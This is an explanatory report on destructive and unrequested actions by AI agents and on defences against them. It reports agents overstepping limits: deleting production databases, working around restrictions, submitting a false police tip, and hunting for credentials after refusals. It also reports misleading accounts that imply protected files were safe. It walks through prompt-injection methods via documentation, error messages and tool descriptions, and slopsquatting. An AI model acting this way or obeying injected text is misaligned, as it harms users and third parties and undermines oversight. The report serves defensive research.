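The July 2026 case turned on a single wrong argument. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Some Prisma commands need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a stored list of past changes. The deletion then went as follows:

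1. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the production database as the shadow database.
2. Prisma treated the production database as disposable and emptied it. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews.
3. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from the list of changes, which was out of date. Two tables that weren't on the list disappeared completely.
4. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to check for damage. It told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame.

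The call was valid but contained a wrong value, like a calendar call with the wrong time zone. It also didn't look dangerous, because someone skimming the agent's commands would have seen "diff", which suggests a comparison, and could easily have missed which database the argument named. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. The only source for this account is the developer's Reddit post.

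The day Antipov's article appeared, Prisma published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), which argues that such losses are the fault of tools, not agents. Railway's CEO had stressed the agent's role. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Railway was defending an existing product and Prisma's post belongs to a series about its newer product, Prisma Next. The remedies Grigorev chose fit Madden's view better. But in three of the four cases, the agent took a step that an ordinarily careful developer would have questioned: deleting a volume to fix a login problem, making changes during a freeze, or passing the live database to a command that needs a disposable one.

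### People who never used the agent

The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday morning, people came to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the discrepancies to take weeks to resolve. Railway recovered the data too late for the Saturday bookings. Nothing suggests that the rental firms had any say in whether an agent worked on the reservation software they had bought.

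An agent can also affect people who have no connection with its user. Anthropic's October 2026 report, "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", covers cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it had a credential problem and looked for another token. Anthropic judged the impact of Claude's actions to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

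In one of the cases, from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported that October. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The API call had very little effect, but none of the protections that helped PocketOS would have applied to it. The false information was in someone else's system, where the agent's operator had no backup to restore and no deletion to cancel. The police had no way of knowing that an agent had written the tip until Anthropic noticed and told them.

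### Why incident reports give no rate

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank cited by Chandler, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so it benefits from a high count.

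Neither count shows how often agents do damage, because nobody knows how many tasks they carried out in the same period. Cyera's 188 cases would mean that about one task in 5,300 went wrong if agents carried out a million tasks, but only one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion. A rising count could mean that agents do damage on a larger share of tasks, or only that more people use them.

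The counts are also unreliable because they include only incidents that became public. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while the customer who had lost production data through the same endpoint eleven days earlier received one reply. Companies have good reason to keep such losses quiet. The press prefers spectacular cases, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, and will almost never report that an agent deleted the wrong calendar event.

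Records of a known incident can be wrong too. Chandler's article of May 4 still reported that PocketOS had recovered with a three-month-old backup, although Crane had announced a week earlier that Railway had found the data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, bases its entry on PocketOS on press reports, so the entry depends on which articles the editors use. Incident reports are good evidence of how damage happens, but estimating how often it happens takes tests or monitoring that also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong.

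### Measured rates of destructive calls

ToolEmu, an early test published by Ruan and colleagues in 2023, used a language model to simulate 36 sets of tools, so that agents could make harmful calls without affecting a real system. Another model graded the agents' actions. Even the safest agent failed in a risky way in 23.9% of the 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could happen with real tools. The models tested are long out of date, and the researchers chose the cases for their risk, so the 23.9% figure is not an estimate for everyday tasks.

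Ordinary office work produces lower figures, such as the 1.9% of WorkBench tasks in which Claude Fable 5 did harm.

There is a more direct measurement for the model in the PocketOS case. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of destructive behavior in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of the tests and Mythos Preview in 18% to 25%. The testers wrote the start of the model's output themselves, a technique called prefilling, so the results show that the newer model was better at avoiding destruction from a difficult starting point, but not how often either model gets into that position unaided.

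The same notes contain a rate from monitoring rather than staged tests. Anthropic detected the model getting around a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may need a hundred of them for a long task. If the cases were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% would mean that nearly 1% of such tasks contained one. The rate also excludes any cases that the monitoring missed.

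The way researchers score a run can change the result more than the choice of model. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave agents a `delete_all_files` tool, which only simulated deletions, and a memory with two conflicting records. One was an instruction to preserve a project directory, `/workspace/project`, and the other was a forged, official-sounding notice that called for a cleanup. The system prompt didn't forbid deletion. Leong tested 29 models with 50 versions of the notice and obtained 14,294 valid runs.

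Leong's original rule counted a run as a deletion only if the call's directory argument contained `/workspace/project`. None of the 50 notices named a directory, so the agents had to choose one, mostly `/workspace`. On a real computer, deleting everything in `/workspace` would normally delete the project inside it, but the rule counted these runs as if the agent had left the files alone. In the first version, from August 2026, Leong gave only the result of that rule. In the October version, Leong gives three results for the same runs and warns readers not to cite the earlier headline figures.

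| What counts as a destructive call | Average rate across models | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The call names the protected directory | 1.2% | 4 of 29 |
| The call names the protected directory or one that contains it | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

The middle row is the best measure of harm because it counts the calls that would have destroyed the protected files. Leong chose this counting rule after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the argument for the rule doesn't depend on the result. The average is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 20.1%, and the models differed widely. GPT-4.1-mini made such a call in response to 46 of the 50 notices, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 0.8% of runs, and eight models never did. The trials covered only models that Leong had access to and ended in August 2026,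 so they don't include the newest models.

Without the forged notice, the rate under the same rule was 0.08%, so the 12.9% mainly measures how agents respond to a planted instruction. A smaller test with ten models comes closer to an accident like the one at PocketOS. Leong replaced the forged notice with a neutral maintenance note containing no instructions, and left out the instruction to preserve files. GPT-4.1-mini made a delete call in 84 of 150 runs and GPT-4.1-nano in 79. The other eight models made none.

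An explicit prohibition seems to help. In another test, the system prompt gave 15 models read-only access and forbade deletion, and 12 of them never made a delete call. GPT-4.1-mini made at least one in 24% of its runs. This test also used new notices, so the prohibition may not explain the whole difference from the 29-model test.

Leong also had two language models read what the agent wrote in each run where it had deleted a parent of the protected directory. In 94% of these runs, the agent reported deleting the workspace, a parent directory or all files. In 62%, it reported a deletion and also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

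## Malicious instructions in documentation and API responses

The forged notice in Leong's tests is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarize the inbox reads the request and may carry it out. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and receive messages from every agent that obeys.

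Agents that learn from documentation are especially hard to protect from malicious instructions, because they have to follow the documentation's instructions to write a correct call. An agent that summarizes email can treat any instruction in the emails as something to report. An agent that writes API calls must follow an instruction to include a required header and ignore an instruction to send a copy of the user's data, even if both are on the same page.

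### From untrusted text to a call

*AgentVisor* (2026) expresses the problem as a function:

```
T_t = A(I_sys, I_u, H_(t−1), C_t)
```

Each call an agent makes depends on the system's instructions, the user's request, the history of earlier calls and results, and any outside text the agent has just retrieved. The model receives all four as one stream of tokens, so outside text can influence which call the agent makes as well as supply facts. Hostile text can still affect a call many steps later, because earlier results stay in the history.

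Suppose a user asks for next week's events, and an attacker has sent the user an invitation with instructions in its description:

1. The agent sends a GET request to the calendar's API.
2. The response includes the attacker's description, and the harness adds it to the model's context.
3. The model mistakes part of the description for an instruction and writes another call.
4. The harness checks this call against the specification, finds nothing wrong, attaches the user's access token and sends it.
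5. The server receives a valid request with a valid credential and carries it out.

The attacker doesn't need a credential because the agent uses the user's. The call that brought in the malicious instructions was the first one, which only read data, so a rule that restricts only writes would have allowed it.

### Documentation and tool descriptions

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies instructions planted in README files, the introductory documentation of software projects. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet asked Claude Fable 5 to summarize a project that contained only a README. In some of the ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. It inspected the code and refused in two trials, and safety classifiers intervened in four.

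Anyone can publish a web page that an agent might fetch. Planting a malicious tool description is harder because, as *Takedown* (2025) points out, the user has to connect to the attacker's MCP server or install the attacker's extension. But *MCPTox* (2025) stresses that once the user has connected, the description is in the model's context before the agent calls any tool. The user may never see the description, since harnesses often show people less of it than they pass to the model. *MCP-38* (2026) also lists ways to hide text in a description.

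*Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) examines attacks in which a malicious tool's description changes one argument of a call the user wanted, even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. The agent might send the right email to the wrong address, and a person who skimmed the call would see the expected tool and mostly the expected values.

### Error messages

Error messages are a natural place for hostile instructions because good ones include instructions for the agent's next step. Woo and colleagues found that agents respond to guidance, and an attacker can exploit this. In an example from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a tool for looking up medical articles returns a fake error, and the agent responds by reading the user's phone number and saving it where the attacker wants it.

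*VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested whether agents obey instructions in an error message more readily than in a successful response. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder each had five tools, including code search and email. The search tool returned text telling the agent to email data to an outside address. When the text came in a successful response, only Qwen3-Coder complied, with two of three versions. When it came in an error message, Gemini and GLM complied with the first version. After one round of changes to the message, all four models had complied at least once.

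The researchers report that error messages tripled the success rate, from 16.7% to 50%. Those figures appear to come from two successes in twelve runs and two in four, and Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also refined the error messages over several rounds, keeping the most effective ones, but didn't refine the successful responses. Error messages may well be more persuasive than successful responses, but this experiment is too small and uneven to establish that.

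Across about 40 versions of the error message per model, GLM-5.1 followed the malicious instruction in 67% of cases, Qwen3-Coder in 65%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28% and GPT-5.5 in 23%. GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in four of the nine cases where it complied, so an agent can recognize an attack and still carry it out. Failed attacks also disrupted the user's work. Qwen3-Coder abandoned the user's task in 88% of runs, more often than it obeyed the attacker.

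Two complete coding agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.5, resisted the same attacks and identified them as attempts to steal data. Patel and Pai attribute this to the agents' project instructions and approval rules, and to a built-in search function that let them ignore the broken tool. An agent that depends on a single API can't switch to another tool in this way.

### Invented packages and addresses

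Attackers can also exploit a model's mistakes, as in an attack called slopsquatting. An agent that writes code often installs packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the model invents a package name, anyone can usually register that name and upload malicious code, and the next agent to invent the same name will install it.

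In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. Invented package names made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.8% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. Commercial models have barely improved, while DeepSeek, the only open model in the new test, has caught up with them. The models answered without looking anything up, so an agent that searches the package registry first may do much better.

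Of the invented package names, 104 came from all five models, so one registration could reach users of several providers, although the registries block some of these names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1%). At least one of the new packages contained malware, while some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

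Checking that a package exists before installing it offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's rates exclude such names because he counts a name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model wrote it.

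Invented web addresses carry a similar risk when the model makes up the server name. Whoever registers that name receives the request, and also the access token if the harness attaches it. A wrong path on the right server usually produces a 404 error. The example.com addresses that GPT-4.1 made up in Mastouri and colleagues' study were safe because nobody can register that domain, but anyone might have been able to register a more realistic guess. Churilov's rates cover only packages, so they don't measure how often models invent server names.

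### How often attacks succeed

The best recent figures come from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built with British and American government institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, taken from public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or spend money. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

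| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen. When it used tools, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts, and in coding the rate was 0.3%.

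These rates are for attacks designed against other models, because Anthropic left out any model that the competitors had targeted. The rates also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5 when it came out. By September the rate was 4.8%, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

An attacker that adapts succeeds far more often. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results for the stronger of two versions of this attacker, with all models reasoning before they answer. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

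| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% → 13% | 38 → 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% → 34% | 40 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% → 18% | 40 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% → 16% | 36 → 35 |

Opus 5 therefore looks robust on a fixed set of attacks but almost defenseless against this attacker. Anthropic considers the test very permissive because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular coding agent, which an attacker can install and practice on.

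Fable 5.1's score is also hard to interpret. A safeguard against hacking misuse redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the requests weren't split at random, so the attacks left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

Repeated attempts matter even when each one is likely to fail. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

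```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

The weaker attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes. At that rate, the formula predicts a success within 200 attempts in 98% of scenarios, but the attacker broke only 18 of 40, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a similar pattern in February 2026 when it operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, the attack success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, compared with 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. In coding, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, but the later results with a stronger attacker suggest that this perfect score may reflect the attacker's weakness as much as the model's robustness.

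Newer models are available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it follows some malicious instructions more readily than its predecessors. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Training models to rank instructions

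Developers can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's and to give text from tools no authority. Ranking the developer above the user seems easier to teach. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks through tools succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI has since released newer models.

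Training a model to resist injection also doesn't stop every attack. *Subverting Tool Arguments* includes results for SecAlign-8B, an open model trained this way. Existing attack methods, used for comparison, succeeded on at most 4% of 75 poisoned tool descriptions from one benchmark, but on 6% to 39% of 18 from another. Neither these results nor OpenAI's isolate the effect of the training or measure how many ordinary tasks a model fails because of it. A model trained to distrust tool text will probably sometimes ignore a legitimate correction in an error message.

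The effect of filters around the model can be measured more directly, by switching them off. In Anthropic's browser tests, 2.64% of attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so this test was easier than the adaptive one. The tests included only attacks, so they don't measure how often auto mode blocks a call that the user wanted.

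Training and filters both target malicious instructions, but *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that forged data in a tool response, such as a false record that a check has passed, can also mislead an agent.

### Separating the text from the decisions

A stricter defense keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. The software tracks where each value came from and can block a call that would use it unsafely. Hostile text can still supply a false value, but it can't add a call to the program. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and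 travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Both figures are for 2025 models, and a newer program-writing model might narrow the gap.

This drawback would probably be greater for an agent that works from documentation, because the planning model needs the documentation to write its program. A developer could give the model a reviewed copy of the specification, but then the agent could no longer learn an unfamiliar API from the web by itself.

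Malicious instructions also make error recovery harder. Patel and Pai propose separating error codes from help text, so that an agent can trust the code without obeying the text. They haven't tested this, and an agent that ignored the text would lose useful information, since Mehan found the specific causes of errors only there.

### Lists of permitted hosts

A harness can also refuse to contact any server that isn't on a fixed list, and attach each access token only to requests for the service that issued it. If the harness enforces these rules on redirects and on code the agent runs, they stop a token from reaching an invented or hostile address even if an attacker has fooled the model. OpenAI uses a more flexible check. Blockchain News reports that when ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, the software either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or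 blocks the transfer.

How much a list of allowed servers limits an agent depends on its job. An agent that only manages Google calendars can work with access to Google's servers alone, while one that has to find and try new APIs would fail any task whose server is missing from the list. A compromise is to let the agent read documentation from unlisted servers but send credentials and user data only to listed ones. Even a read request can leak that data, however, because the agent can include it in the URL.

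The attacker's call can also go to a permitted host. In Patel and Pai's experiment, the agent sent the stolen data with its ordinary email tool, so a list that allowed the user's email service would not have blocked the message.

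## Asking a person to confirm a call

A user could stop an email full of stolen data if the harness showed it before sending it. Confirmation, a person's approval of a particular call before it runs, adds a pause to the loop:

1. The model writes a call, and the harness checks whether its rules require approval.
2. If they do, the harness holds the call and shows the person the endpoint or tool and the arguments.
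3. The person approves or denies the call.
4. After an approval, the harness sends the call. After a denial, it informs the model, which can try something else or ask what the user wants.

The details shown to the person must come from the call itself, because an agent that has misunderstood a call or obeyed an attacker will describe it wrongly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a new check if the arguments change after the review. Otherwise the harness could send a different call from the one the person approved.

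### MCP's guidance and labels

Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. The harness should also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them, so that a person can catch private data. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a harness that never asks a person to confirm a call can still comply with MCP.

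The server's developer labels tools as read-only, destructive or idempotent, and a harness must treat those labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported in March that most harnesses trust any server the user has chosen to install, and that none shows the labels in its approval dialogs. Many servers have no labels. A harness that strictly applied MCP's cautious defaults to those servers would ask the user to confirm even harmless calls, such as weather lookups.

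The labels are even less useful for an agent that writes its own API calls, because each label describes a whole tool rather than a single call. Cloudflare's tool for executing code can list firewall rules or delete them, and its label is the same in both cases, so the harness would have to examine each call to tell them apart.

### When asking is worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that a call is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong call runs, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *k* the cost of asking. Without confirmation, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With confirmation, the expected cost is:

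```
p × (1 − c) × L + k
```

Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

```
p × L × c > k
```

Suppose 1% of calls are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those. Asking the reviewer to confirm a deletion that could cost $50,000 is then worth up to $250, while asking about a read that could cost ten cents is worth at most a twentieth of a cent.

The cost *k* includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good calls the reviewer denies by mistake. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes 33 seconds, the time alone costs 55 cents. With the same *p* and *c*, asking is then worthwhile only if a wrong call could lose more than $110.

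The loss is hard to estimate, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. The PocketOS agent would have put *L* close to zero, because it expected to delete only test data. The catch rate also isn't fixed. If frequent questions make reviewers less attentive, a dialog about a harmless call takes up the reviewer's time and also makes them more likely to miss the next dangerous call.

### How people approve in practice

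Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most calls are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

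At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about the $50,000 deletion is worth $68 instead of $250. At 5%, it is worth $25.

The testers had none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change. Still, the decline over a session fits older research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

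Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening can work when a long task drifts off course, but it comes too late when a single request deletes a database.

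Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, as they would under the decision rule. Anthropic's test suggests that these self-reports are optimistic.

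### Judging a call by reading it

Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell from a call whether it is safe. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are permitted. The problem is in the file's history, which an ordinary approval dialog doesn't show.

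The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
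| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when displays gave more information, though these displays took longer to read. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These reviewers still caught 45% to 76% of the unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Reviewing in practice is more like Anthropic's test.

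Some commands can't be judged from their text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two projects in which an agent proposes running `make clean && make` to remove old build files and rebuild the program. The command does this in one project, but in the other a configuration file makes it delete the source code. An API call can be just as hard to judge. A reviewer of the PocketOS request would have seen `volumeDelete` and an ID, with no sign that the ID belonged to the live database. A useful dialog would look up the ID first and show the volume's name, environment and contents.

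People outside the software industry face the same problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day, with its actions described in plain language. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. The table covers those seven.

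| How the system handled permission | Approved when asked | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote their own rules set 81% of them to "ask", so the rules mostly postponed the decision. It is unclear why this group then approved more. Yan recruited some of its members later than the rest. The approval rates also overstate the harm, because people may welcome some unrequested actions. Among participants asked about every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% approved deleting the timesheet.

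The middle row is the most instructive for a harness designer. The model referred all 7 unrequested actions to the user, along with 3 of the 11 necessary ones, but people still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions.

### Automatic approval by rules and models

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with automatic decisions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. As Anthropic describes it, a call passes through up to three stages:

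1. Fixed rules approve tools that only read or search, along with any narrow permissions the user has set.
2. The software approves edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model, judges everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into an approval.

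When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted something the user had written as permission. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

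With a 0.4% rate of needless blocks, an agent would meet at least one in about a third of tasks with 100 calls, if blocks were independent. Most needless blocks only require the agent to try again.

In the later test with 1,053 commands, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous ones. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed 6 that they caught, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users often choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

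Independent results are less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, and Yan reports that some actions beyond the user's authority got through. Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, gives a model a summary of the effects, and reverses the command if the model rejects them. They tested both on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which careless work does harm, and YoloFS-Ext, a set of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hides something destructive. Each of these YoloFS-Ext tasks also has a safe version that uses the same command.

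| Approval system | Harm in SABER | Harm in YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the calls in both systems, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same harness. They suggest an approver performs much better when it has information about what a command does.

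This approach doesn't carry over to most API calls. Caper's sandbox has no network access, because it can't undo changes on someone else's server. The sandbox can show that a program tried to contact a service, but not what the service would have done.

Approvers differ partly because of the choice of model. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow explicit access rules, using 1,215 requests with known answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of 767 permitted ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests. GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model OpenAI built for enforcing policies, refused 174 of the permitted ones.

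As a second approver, Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. It caught the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B had to fill in a structured review for each of 160 requests and failed to give a usable answer for about three quarters of them. The harness blocked every request without a usable answer, so a count of blocked calls would have made the model look strict when it was failing to complete the review.

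### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that could recognize its own doubtful calls would need to ask only about those. In Wu and colleagues' SABER runs without an approver, GLM-5.3-Flash declined or paused for the user before any harm in 9.1% of tasks and did harm in 19.7%. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped in 1.0% and did harm in 52.7%. Stopping wasn't always necessary, since GLM completed more than half of the tasks safely. With Caper, which explains why it blocks a command, GLM stopped in 19.1% of tasks, so the agent responded to evidence of danger.

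Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. That comparison doesn't measure whether it asks about the right things. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares written rules with an enforced block on destructive endpoints, reports that Claude Code asked a person in 11 of 180 steps. Another agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, tried to call an endpoint named `/admin/calendar/purge`. The software refused seven times as the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent reported all this afterwards, but it should have asked a person after the first refusal.

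Agents seem better at asking when they know information is missing than when they are confidently wrong. In Li's tests, for example, a misleading lookup made frontier models less likely to ask the operator. An agent that wrongly assumes a deletion is safe, as the one at PocketOS did, has no reason to ask, so the harness should decide whether to hold a destructive call.

### Which calls to confirm

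In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Yan's results partly support this preference, since asking about every action blocked the most overreach. But Yan's session had 18 prompts, and Anthropic's testers had become much less careful by the fiftieth prompt.

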